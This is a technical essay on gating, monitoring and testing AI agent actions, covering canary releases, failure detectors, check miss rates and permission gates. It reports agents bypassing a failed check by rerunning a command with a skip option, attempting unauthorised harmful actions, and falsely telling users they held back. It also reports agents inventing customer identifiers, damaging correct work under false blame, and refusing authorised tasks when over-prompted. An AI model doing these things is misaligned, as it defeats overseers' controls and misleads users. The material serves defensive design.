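The tests take a few seconds, and the third would have caught the broken checkout in Caimito Agile Life's example. The runtime reads the database directly, so a false success message from the service can't make a test pass. It then cancels the test order, as it would clean up a canary write. The team, not the agent, should write the expected results, as with the invariants for a database change.

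Now suppose the new version never releases the database connection it opens to save each order. Each server can have 50 connections open at once, and the five tests use at most three, so they all pass. Each server normally handles ten orders a minute, so the new version would stop saving orders after about five minutes of real traffic. If the runtime deployed it to all twenty servers at once, the whole shop would stop taking orders.

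Sending 60 test orders would reveal this fault, but not one that affects only customers with an old discount code.

### Comparing the new version with the old

A canary release sends a small share of real requests to the new version while the old version handles the rest. In the example, one server out of twenty receives 5% of the orders. When that server runs out of connections, the other nineteen can continue processing orders.

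The runtime has to measure the old and new versions separately. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests. The error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation, but the difference is obvious when each version's error rate is measured separately.

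Google recommends choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that best reflect problems for users. For a web service, the best are usually the share of failed requests and the response time. Processor use is less suitable because it can rise without affecting users, and repeated false alarms lead people to ignore the comparison. The order service should also count how many checkouts end in a saved order, since a faulty version can return a success message without saving anything.

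The best control group is the old version, running at the same time on similar servers. Comparing the service before and after a release is risky because customers' behaviour changes over time. If the release is on a Monday, for example, the comparison may be between a weekend and a working day. A newly started server may be slow until it has loaded frequently used data, so it is fairer to restart a server running the old version and use it as the control.

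A fault in the new version can also affect the servers running the old one. If the database limits total connections, the faulty order server could use up connections that the old servers need. Both versions would then fail, and comparing them might show no difference. Google therefore recommends fixed limits as well, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service. It also advises running only one canary release at a time, so that one change doesn't distort the results of another.

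The comparison should last long enough to include a representative mix of requests and, if possible, a busy period, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load. At ten orders a minute, half an hour provides 300 orders, which by the earlier calculation gives a 95% chance of including at least one order affected by a fault that occurs in 1% of orders. Distinguishing such a fault from the usual errors takes longer. Each measurement must also cover only the period of the comparison. If a canary has run for 30 minutes, a count of errors over the past hour will include errors from before it started.

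Some changes need much longer testing. For a new prompt in an application built on a language model, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending it 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while monitoring user feedback, errors and delays.

There is little public evidence on how many failures canary releases prevent. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

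### Finding the deployment to blame

The comparison is harder when many teams deploy at once. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, about 45% of machine groups received several deployments in a day. Errors that appear after one deployment may come from another, or from failing hardware. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to find the cause of such errors and stop bad deployments.

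Gandalf reads crashes, failed requests, performance data and the record of every deployment. It predicts the number of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and flags any count that differs from the prediction by more than four standard deviations. Each fault counts as a vote against every deployment that reached the same machine shortly before it, and faults within the first hour after a deployment carry the most weight. Faults that came before a deployment count in its favour. Gandalf also tests whether the faults are concentrated on machines that received the deployment. Finally, it decides whether the deployment may continue, based partly on how many machines and customers are affected.

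A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. The slower analysis is needed for faults that appear later, such as one in a network update that made machines crash 24 to 72 hours after installation.

During eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on customers' host machines. Of the deployments it flagged as faulty, 92.4% actually were, and no bad deployment of this kind caused a major outage. It stopped 99.2% of the suspicious deployments before they reached the main production regions.

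For the services that manage those machines, Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional deployments. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report that it caught 99.8% of the faults, but it caught 37 and missed two, which is 94.9%. The higher figure seems to be the share of all deployments without a missed fault. Gandalf missed one fault because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty program reported a general timeout instead of a specific error, so clear error messages help monitoring software as well as agents.

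People can also explain away a correct alarm. When Gandalf stopped one update in an early test region, the responsible team said from experience that the errors were unrelated to its change, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that its change was at fault. An agent trying to finish its task could make the same argument, which is a good reason not to let it override the result.

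### Continuing or going back

If the new version passes, the runtime should send it more traffic in stages and repeat the comparison at each stage. Gandalf once stopped an update late in its release because the update was incompatible with another program in a single French region. Only three customer subscriptions were affected.

Before the release begins, the team should set the limits at which it will be stopped. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that modify themselves, requires an explicit stop condition and someone or something with the authority to stop the release. Restoring the old version, like rolling back a database, doesn't undo outside effects such as charges to customers.

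Rolling back a deployment works only if the old version can use the data the new one has written. The runtime can test this before release by having the old version read the test order that the new version wrote during the smoke test. The old version will also fail if the new one has removed a database column it uses, so it is safer to add the new column in one deployment and remove the old column in a later one, when the team no longer expects to roll back.

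### The CrowdStrike crash

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file of attack-detection rules that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike regards such files as configuration data rather than code, and released them without the staged rollout it now considers necessary. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why its checks failed.

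The definition for this type of rule listed 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble as long as every rule accepted anything as the 21st value, because the software never had to read it. All the rules in the automated tests and the first few releases were like this. On July 19, one of two new rules required a specific 21st value. The software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

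CrowdStrike's validator had passed the new rules because it checked them against the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values. The company had tested this type of rule in the real software when it introduced the type, but it did not test each new rule that way before release. A smoke test that loaded the file on one Windows computer and triggered the rule would have crashed that computer.

A staged release could have limited the crashes to the first group of computers, although it would not have removed the fault. The software evaluated the new rules at the next relevant Windows event, so the first crashes would probably have appeared quickly. Reversing the update was difficult because the software loads early in Windows startup, and a computer could crash again before it received a corrected file. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the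 release.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the software check it. It now tests every new rule before release and tests each field with specific values. It also releases new rules in stages, pausing after each one to collect data, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

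## Finding out what the checks miss

ZooKeeper stores small shared records for other programs, such as which server is in charge. One of ZooKeeper's servers, the leader, handles every write. The other servers replace the leader if it stops sending them short "ping" messages. Apache ZooKeeper's *Network issues can cause cluster to hang due to near-deadlock* describes a failure in which the pings kept arriving while writes could hang for more than 15 minutes.

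The leader was copying its data to another machine, and it locked each record while sending it so that nothing could change the record during the transfer. Then the other machine disappeared from the network. Under Linux's default settings, the leader kept trying to send for over 15 minutes while holding the lock. The next request to change that record had to wait for the lock, and all later writes waited behind it. A separate part of the program sent the pings and never needed the lock, so the pings continued and the followers did not replace the leader. The fix is to copy the record while holding the lock, then send the copy after releasing it.

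The pings correctly showed that the leader was running and reachable, but not that it could write. If a runtime requests a service's status before letting an agent change data, its check has the same weakness. A test write with a time limit would be better evidence.

### Failures that leave the program running

Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, call this a partial failure, because some of the program's functions stop working while others continue. They studied 100 such failures, 20 from each of five widely used systems: ZooKeeper, the database Cassandra, the file system HDFS, the Apache web server and Mesos, which manages groups of machines. In 48 cases a function got stuck, and in 17 one became so slow it was barely usable. Fifteen failures were silent. For example, the system lost data or returned a wrong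 result without reporting an error.

In 71 cases, the failure needed a particular environment, a particular input or a fault in another process. One ZooKeeper failure occurred only when the length field of a record was corrupt. Tests before release rarely create such conditions, and a check in production can also miss the failure if its input or setup differs from the one that triggers it. In 68 cases, the program did not recover until somebody restarted or repaired it. Diagnosis took a median of six days and five hours, partly because the symptoms were misleading.

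The sample came from bug reports, so it leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The true share of silent failures may therefore be higher than 15%.

### Probes, signals and imitations

Lou, Huang and Smith distinguish three kinds of checker. A probe sends the program a test request and examines the reply. A signal checker reads a health indicator, such as the number of waiting requests or the errors in a log. An imitation checker repeats the program's risky operations on copies of the data the program is currently handling.

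Their tool, OmegaGen, builds imitations from a program's source code:

1. It finds the code that runs continuously, and skips one-off tasks such as creating a database.
2. It keeps the operations that depend on their surroundings, such as writing a file, using the network or waiting for a lock. It drops calculations, which ordinary tests can check.
3. It adds instructions to the program that pass the current data to the checker.
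4. It redirects the checker's writes to a test file in the same folder. The checker can't damage the real file, but a faulty disk will affect both.
5. It runs the checker alongside the program and reports any error, as well as any operation that takes more than four seconds or becomes much slower than usual.

PCHECK, described earlier, runs similar imitations of code that uses settings, but only once, at startup.

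The researchers reproduced 22 real failures in six systems, taking about a week for each. They compared OmegaGen's imitations with four kinds of detector they wrote by hand.

| Detector | Failures caught, of 22 | Highest false-alarm rate in any system | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitations | 20 | 1.2% of checks, or 0.07% with confirmation | 5.0–6.6% |
| Signals from logs and health measures | 11 | 9.6% | Not reported |
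| Memory, disk and thread monitoring | 9 | 6.3% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Monitoring of replies to clients | 7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Probes | 3 | 0% | 0.2–3.2% |

The probes missed 19 of the 22 failures, including the ZooKeeper one, which an imitation detected in about four seconds. Probes are still worth running because they slow the system less and raised no false alarms. When a probe fails, something is probably wrong, but a successful probe is weak evidence that the whole service works.

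The detectors ran every second, so a false-alarm rate of 1.2% means about 43 false alarms an hour from a single checker. Before raising an alarm, OmegaGen can repeat the failed operation or call a related function of the program to confirm the failure. With this step, the highest rate was 0.07%, or about 2.5 false alarms an hour. The imitations raised no false alarms during 12 hours of steady work, only under heavy load or when the researchers injected brief errors.

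Of the 20 failures OmegaGen caught, 8 needed rules that a person had written for that particular system. In a separate test with faults injected at random, it caught 13 of 16. It also exposed a new bug in a later version of ZooKeeper. The developers had fixed a function that held a lock while sending data, but had overlooked another function that did the same.

A runtime usually can't add imitations to someone else's service, but a team can apply the same principle to its own checks. A check is more likely to reveal a fault if, like a canary write and unlike a request for a status page, it performs the same kind of operation as the planned action, along the same path and with similar data.

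### Checks on meaning

Imitations detect errors and delays, so they miss silent failures, which cause neither. To recognise a wrong result, a checker needs a statement of what the right result would be. Writing these statements by hand for a large system takes a long time, so three related projects derive them from tests that developers have already written.

Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied 109 silent failures in nine systems. In 73% of them, a test already covered the guarantee the system violated. The tests missed the failures because they tried only a few examples, often with one configuration and one order of events.

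In 40% of the cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. HDFS, for example, is supposed to spread the copies of a file's data across different racks of machines. In one case it did so when it wrote the data, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on the same rack. A postcondition check immediately after the write would have passed. Maintenance, such as an upgrade or the removal of a machine, triggered 23% of the failures, so important checks are worth repeating during and after such work.

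The tool Oathkeeper learns rules from failures that developers have already fixed. Developers usually add a test for the bug they fixed, and Oathkeeper runs this test on both the repaired and faulty versions while recording events inside the system. It then uses 18 patterns, such as "whenever A happens, B must follow", to generate rules from these events. It keeps the rules that hold in the repaired version and fail in the faulty one, then discards any that fail during the system's other tests. In production, it checks recent events against the remaining rules every second.

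One ZooKeeper bug left temporary records in place after the program that created them had disconnected. The rules that Oathkeeper derived from this bug also detected a failure that users reported nine months later, which had a different cause but the same effect. Oathkeeper caught six of seven newer failures. The researchers chose these seven because they broke guarantees related to the older failures, so the result doesn't show how well the rules detect unfamiliar problems. In the failure that Oathkeeper missed, a program received a notice that a record had been created instead of one that it had changed. One of Oathkeeper's 18 rule patterns could have expressed the necessary rule, but the test for the older failure wasn't good enough for Oathkeeper to find it. In a trial, 4 to 12% of the rules that came into use raised false alarms.

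*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) presents T2C, a tool that builds checkers from the assertions in ordinary tests and needs no past failure. For example, one HDFS test creates a file, takes a snapshot, adds data to the file and asserts that the snapshot's length has stayed the same. T2C keeps the instructions that read the snapshot and compare the lengths, replaces the specific file and length with variables, and records the sequence of operations that came before the assertion. When users perform a matching sequence on any file in production, T2C runs the comparison. It tries to leave out every instruction that would change data, and it drops checkers that raise an alarm during other tests that pass.

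T2C produced 672 checkers for four systems. The researchers reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported. T2C's checkers caught 15 of them, and Oathkeeper's rules caught 5. Running a sample of the original tests directly against the production system caught one, and on average 47.4% of those tests' results were false alarms, compared with 0.6 to 3.2% for T2C. T2C missed failures when the system had no test for the broken guarantee, or when the test had no useful assertion or was too tangled to generalise. After the researchers wrote a short test for one of the five missed failures, T2C turned it into a checker that caught the failure.

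T2C has trouble with constants in tests. Suppose a test adds the number 1 to an empty list and asserts that the list's length is 1. The expected length could be the value added or the count of additions, and the code alone may not show which. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the checkers, because a model can often infer which is meant from names and comments. Each checker also keeps its own record of what the system should contain.

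FlyCatcher's checker keeps its own record of the expected state, which helps it catch faults that a test's examples miss. One ZooKeeper test adds a child to a node, removes it and asserts that the list of children is empty. A faulty version that always returns an empty list passes this test. The checker's record contains one child after the addition, so an empty list at that point exposes the fault.

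With Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, FlyCatcher produced 300 correct checkers from 400 tests, compared with 88 for T2C. A checker counted as correct if it raised no alarm during the system's full test suite, so these counts don't measure what the checkers miss. Only 48 of the model's first drafts passed validation, but 334 passed after FlyCatcher returned error messages and failed tests to the model.

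To measure misses, Souza and colleagues planted 3,366 small faults in ZooKeeper's code. The tests missed 1,822, and FlyCatcher's checkers caught 26 of those, or 1.4%. The researchers inspected 30 of the remaining faults: 18 did not change the program's behaviour, and the tests had never triggered the other 12. None of the 30 was a harmful fault that took effect and got past a checker, so the low rate reflects the planted faults and the tests more than the checkers. T2C caught 5 of the same 26 faults, but the researchers tried it only on faults that FlyCatcher had already caught, so the comparison is unfair to T2C.

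FlyCatcher's checkers cost an average of $0.60 per test to create. They lengthened test runs by 2.7% for ZooKeeper and 40.3% for the database HBase, although Souza and colleagues expect less slowdown in normal use.

### Why a check misses

The failures in these studies and in earlier sections have six main causes. Each could affect the deletion of a stored artifact:

| Cause | Example | What would help |
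|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the fact | The runtime counts references, but not whether this is the last good version of the artifact | Reviewing incidents and near misses for conditions that were false |
| The fact is out of reach | Another company downloads the artifact every month, and no table records this | Taking the artifact offline for longer than a month before deleting it |
| Wrong input | The runtime counts references to `a-17`, but the call deletes `a-71` | Taking the identifier from the call itself |
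| Stale source | The count comes from a standby database that is ten minutes behind | Reading the main database as part of the write |
| Rule written wrongly | The rule blocks only if there is more than one reference, so an artifact with exactly one user passes | Testing zero, one and two references |
| Harm that appears later | Next week, someone starts a job from an old template that needs the artifact | Keeping a copy that the team can restore |

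The five hazards that Zheng and colleagues' conditions missed belong in the first row because nobody had included the relevant facts. A badly written rule can also block safe actions. For example, only 5% of the baggage gate's blocks were correct.

The remedies differ, so a team needs to find the cause of each miss before changing anything. Reading the main database doesn't help if the check looked up the wrong artifact. The runtime should therefore log the target in the call, the target the check looked up, the value it read, the source and time of that value, and the version of the rule. If the two targets differ, the input was wrong. If the targets match but the value was out of date, the source was stale. If the value was correct and the rule should have blocked the action, the fault is in the rule. If no check covered the false condition, the team has to find out whether the runtime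 could have read the fact.

### Measuring a check

A team can't find most misses by reviewing the actions that a check has allowed. In the earlier example, one proposed deletion in 500 was wrong and the check caught 90% of the wrong ones, so about one allowed deletion in 5,000 is a miss. A random sample of 300 allowed deletions has only a 6% chance of containing one. The team has to create violations or use ones it already has:

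1. **Plant known violations.** On a restored copy of production, create artifacts with every kind of reference that the system allows, then have the runtime try to delete them. Include some orphans, which it should be able to delete. Also recreate the other causes of a miss, for example by pausing updates to the standby.
2. **Replay past incidents.** Restore the data to its state just before the incident and send the same command through the check. Count the incidents that inspired the check separately, because it will naturally catch those.
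3. **Audit a random sample of blocks.** Have a person decide whether each blocked action was really unsafe. This shows how many of the blocks were correct, but not how many unsafe actions got through.
4. **Repeat the measurement after the system changes.** A new table may contain references that the check doesn't count, and a new tool may reach the artifacts by another route. A new model may make different mistakes.

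FlyCatcher's results show why somebody should confirm that each planted violation does harm. If 18 of 30 planted deletions are safe, the check should allow them, and counting them as misses makes the check look worse than it is. Somebody other than the check's author should also choose the violations. An author who has forgotten that services can refer to artifacts will probably leave services out of the planted cases too.

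Teams should report results separately for each kind of violation. Suppose a team plants 95 artifacts with references in the main table and 5 with references in a configuration file. A check that reads only the main table will score 95% overall, even though it misses every reference in a configuration file.

The team should also record how often each check runs in normal work, because a check that has never run will show no false alarms or missed problems even if it doesn't work. In a trial of Oathkeeper on ZooKeeper, only 11% of the rules were used, because the conditions for the others never arose. In the trial of T2C, 56% of the checkers ran on average.

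### How much a small test shows

Because each realistic failure takes so long to reproduce, most of these studies have small samples. T2C's 15 out of 20 is a catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If it were 51%, T2C would catch 15 or more of 20 failures by luck about 2.5% of the time. If it were 91%, it would catch 15 or fewer about as often. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other tests:

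| Test | Caught | Range for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaGen's imitations | 20 of 22 (91%) | 71–99% |
| Hand-written signal checks | 11 of 22 (50%) | 28–72% |
| T2C | 15 of 20 (75%) | 51–91% |
| Oathkeeper on newer failures | 6 of 7 (86%) | 42–100% |

The ranges for imitations and signals overlap slightly, but both methods were tested on the same failures, so they can be compared case by case. The imitations caught 11 failures that the signals missed, and the signals caught 2 that the imitations missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

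The width of the range affects how much a team should rely on a check. Out of 10,000 proposed deletions with 20 wrong ones, a check that catches 91% lets through about two, while one that catches 51% lets through about ten. With the earlier costs, the check is worth running in either case, but ten lost artifacts may justify more spending on backups. Planting 200 violations instead of 20 would narrow the range. If the check caught 150 of them, its true catch rate would probably be between 68% and 81%. If a check catches all of 60 planted violations, its miss rate is probably below about 5%, by the rule of three.

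These ranges account only for chance. If the planted violations are easier to detect than the ones agents really cause, the test will underestimate how often the checks miss real violations. Planting more of the same kind will narrow the range without correcting that error.

### Checks that miss the same things

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 25% of wrong deletions. If their misses are independent, the second misses a quarter of what the first misses, so together they miss 6.25%. If both read the same faulty source, the second may miss everything the first misses, so together they still miss 25%.

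Of the 22 failures in the 2020 study, the four hand-written detectors together caught 14. Their individual scores imply that they would have caught about 18 if they had missed failures independently. The probes found three failures, and the detector that monitored only the program's replies to clients also caught all three. The probes called some of the program's functions with made-up requests, but many of the failures affected internal work that neither detector covered.

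Methods that work differently can cover each other's gaps. The signals caught both failures that the imitations missed, so together the two methods caught all 22. One of the two occurred because a server couldn't find the network address of a newly added machine. OmegaGen had classed the faulty operation as a harmless calculation and had not imitated it. In the later tests, Oathkeeper's rules caught three of the five failures that T2C missed, bringing their combined total to 18 of 20. Such pairs may not do as well on new failures, but they are better candidates than two versions of the same check.

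When an agent writes both a deletion and its test, the same mistake can affect both, just as checks can share a data source. FlyCatcher reduces a similar risk by hiding the tested functions' code from the model that writes the checker. Otherwise, the model might copy a fault from the code into the checker, which would then miss that fault.

A team can measure how much its checks overlap by running every planted violation through all of them, even after one has blocked the action. If the first check misses 25 of 100 violations, the second check's added value depends on how many of those 25 it catches. The team can also break one data source at a time in a test environment, for example by making the reference service return zero for everything and then trying to delete an artifact that is in use. If every check passes, they all depend on that service, and the team should add a check that reads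 from somewhere else.

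## Deciding what the agent may do after each result

Measuring a check gives a team estimates of the share of violations the check catches and the share of safe actions it blocks. To decide what the agent may do after a result, the team also has to estimate how often the agent proposes unsafe actions.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposed actions violate a condition, and that a check catches 75% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. For 10,000 proposals, the results are:

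| Result | Unsafe actions | Safe actions | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50 | 9,310 | 0.5% |
| Block | 150 | 490 | 23% |

If an action passes the check, the chance that it is a violation falls from 2% to about 0.5%. If the check blocks it, the chance rises to 23%, so more than three-quarters of blocked actions are safe.

Whether a 0.5% remaining risk is low enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If the runtime can undo the action for $50, the expected loss is about 27 cents per action, and the agent should go ahead. If the action is irreversible and a mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss is about $534 per action. A second check with the same rates and independent misses would reduce that to about $141, but would block another 466 of the 9,310 safe actions. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible action with this much at stake.

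Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a gate in real use. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the coding agent's riskier commands so that the user doesn't have to. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something harmful that the user had not authorised. If 2% of proposed actions were unsafe, 81% of this gate's blocks would be correct, and about 0.35% of the actions it passed would be unsafe. Reducing false blocks makes a block much stronger evidence that an action is unsafe, but it hardly changes the risk that remains after a pass, which depends mainly on the miss rate. Because the miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, it could be between about 8% and 30%.

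### A response for each result

The runtime can let the action proceed, reduce its scope, stage it, ask a person or halt the task. Staging means first taking a step that the runtime can undo, such as renaming a table before dropping it.

| Result of the check | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Proceed, then check the postcondition | Stage it. If that is impossible, ask a person before the final check |
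| Fail | Block the call and reduce the scope: accept a narrower call if it passes | Halt the task until a person has found the reason |
| Error or timeout | Rerun the check. If it fails again, reduce the scope to a few items with saved copies | Rerun the check. If it fails again, ask a person to confirm the fact another way, or halt |
| Out of date | Rerun the check and use the new result | Rerun the check as part of the write. If the system can't do that, halt |

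A compensatable action belongs in the right-hand column until the team has tested its recovery steps. A failed tripwire should halt the task whichever column the action is in.

Any approval has to come before the final check, because the facts can change while the person decides.

The best response also depends on what is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish three cases. If the call lacks a required detail, the agent should ask the user for it. If the runtime can't confirm a fact, it should make one limited attempt to look it up and then hand the decision to a person. If nobody has authorised the action, the agent should describe exactly what it will change and request approval. When the runtime hands over a decision, it should tell the person what the agent tried and which condition remains unmet, so that they don't have to reconstruct the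 task.

### When the check gives no answer

A fail-open gate lets the action through when the check crashes or times out, and a fail-closed gate blocks it.

The argument for failing open is that a failed check shouldn't stop all work. If every action needs a response from one permissions service, an outage there stops every agent, including the one that could restart the service. Most of the unchecked actions would also have been safe (98% in the example above).

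The conditions that make an action risky can also stop its check from finishing. For example, a row count may time out because the table is much larger than expected or the database is overloaded, and a large deletion is especially risky in either case. If a gate fails open, allowing actions when its check can't finish, a broken check can also go unnoticed for months because the agents keep finishing their tasks. Gates on irreversible actions should therefore fail closed, blocking the action. Gates on reversible actions can fail open within a small limit, provided the runtime alerts someone whenever it skips a check.

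A limit on retries can also make a gate fail open. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that let an agent revise each rejected call. After three rejections in a row, the runtime carried out the last proposal anyway to keep the run going. This happened in 28 runs, fewer than 1.5% of those with a gate. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, only one success disappeared, so failing closed would have barely reduced the number of successes. More retries would not have helped, because the gate had rejected all three proposals for the same reason.

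Claude Code's auto mode stops after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. It then asks the user to approve actions, or ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a similar default for unattended runs where no mode has been chosen. Claude Code then refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has already allowed it, for example with a rule.

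### What to tell the agent after a block

A blocked agent often tries again, and each new attempt is another chance for the gate to miss. If a gate catches 75% of unsafe attempts and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of three unsafe attempts gets through is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. An exact check returns the same result for the same call, but an agent may reword the call or use another tool.

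Zheng and colleagues tested how the message after a block affects these retries. They used 1,839 cases in which a change had made the proposed action unsafe, so that no retry could be safe. Each agent received four different messages about the same block:

| What the message contained | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a reading from a copy that could be out of date | 48.2% |
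| The version had changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A precondition had failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which precondition had failed, with its present value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from providing the current state and explaining that a precondition had failed. Naming the precondition lowered the retry rate by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. All four models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their retry rates varied widely. With the least informative message, Llama-3.2-3B retried in 96.5% of cases and Phi-4-mini in 21.8%. The gate would still have had to check every retry, so the message reduces the number of attempts but doesn't replace the gate.

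For the artifact, a good message would be "Not deleted. Required: no references. Found: 2 references, from job-14 and job-22." The check has already read those values, so it can report them without another lookup.

An agent can respond to such a message by removing the obstacle instead of reconsidering the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran the command with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode's messages therefore include an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. The runtime should also refuse options that skip checks, and the agent shouldn't have permission to delete the two references.

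### False alarms about finished work

A false alarm can delay an agent. If a monitor or a colleague wrongly blames the agent's finished work for a fault, the agent may also alter correct work in an attempt to fix it.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a benchmark of this situation. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent either completes some work correctly or takes over correct work from an earlier session. A message then blames that work for a problem. The files contain evidence that supports the work, but the facts that would settle the matter are in a system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

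In tests of 14 models in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. Weaker models usually accepted the claim that the work was at fault and made the damaging change. Stronger models often found evidence that the work was correct but damaged it anyway. In one task, a manager blamed a website's certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would turn off secure connections, but still removed it. Three other models kept the setting and asked for the certificate provider's records.

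On average, the models used the available evidence less when they had just finished and checked the work themselves than when they had inherited it with saved evidence.

Mao and colleagues then tested three protections with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four agent programs. To measure harm, they replayed later events, such as visits to a website, and calculated the share that failed.

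| Protection | Average harm | Reduction in harm | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | – | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule: an instruction not to undo verified work without new evidence that the agent can check | 11.4% | 67% | 13.2% |
| Irreversible-action gate: the runtime holds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 9.6% | 72% | 11.9% |
| Live-signal gate: the same hold, but only after signs that the agent has accepted false blame or ignored evidence | 8.9% | 74% | 10.8% |

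The evidence rule is only a prompt, yet it achieved most of the reduction and was the best of the three at stopping agents from accepting blame. The live-signal gate did slightly better than the simpler gate but requires something to monitor the transcript, so most teams should start with the rule and the simpler gate. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the results can't show how often these protections would block a repair that was needed.

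The same protections make sense after a failed postcondition. The runtime should report the measured and expected values without attributing the failure to a particular step. It should also run any proposed repair through the same checks as the original action.

### What a gate costs

Most of the gates described earlier are short programs that finish in milliseconds. A gate that uses a language model needs much more computation. Sah and colleagues tested two open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. In their gated versions, the same model planned each step, wrote the tool call, and then reviewed it. These versions used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent that made the tool call directly. The researchers call this overhead the verifier tax.

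The extra work improved the results very little. In the retail tasks, the gate blocked 94.1% of the 20-billion-parameter model's rule-breaking proposals. But in most settings, with or without a gate, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they found an acceptable way to finish about 21% of the time in the simpler tasks and almost never in the harder retail ones, although the lowest figures come from very few cases.

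Much of the trouble came from invented identifiers. When one customer declined to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, found an account, and used it. A separate audit found this type of problem in 93.7% of the larger model's retail runs. A model that reads the conversation can easily miss an invented identifier, but a program can require every identifier to appear in a user message or an earlier tool result. Sah and colleagues propose such a check, which would need no extra model calls.

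Both models are far weaker than today's best, so the low success rates may not carry over. Having a model review every call still takes extra computation. Auto mode reduces this by skipping the review for file reads and edits within the project. All other calls get a quick yes-or-no review, and the model reasons at length only about the calls this review flags. The quick review alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the longer review reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it released some harmful actions that the quick review had caught.

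### How often agents stop by themselves

Gates matter partly because agents don't reliably stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are almost identical, but one contains a reason not to act, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and stopped correctly in 59.1% of those where they should stop.

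The agents were no more careful when the task would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Three models that should have stopped tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented it. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already received it in a tool result.

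The newest model in the study was GPT-5.5, so current models may do better. Among the models tested, Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping from one generation to the next, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

Telling an agent to be more careful can make it refuse legitimate work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven older models 120 tasks in which they should pause and 24 that the user had fully authorised. With no safety instructions, GPT-4o completed 79.2% of the authorised tasks. With instructions to pause when something was missing, it completed only one of the 24 (4.2%). When the runtime enforced the same conditions instead, GPT-4o completed 91.7% of the authorised tasks, and 90.0% of the hazardous actions were blocked. Across all seven models, enforcement blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let through 75% to 92% of authorised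 tasks. Because there were so few authorised tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

### Human approval is a limited resource

Several cells in the decision table require a person's review, but people can review only a limited number of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 2% of requests were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%.

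In a controlled study, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not depend on session length.

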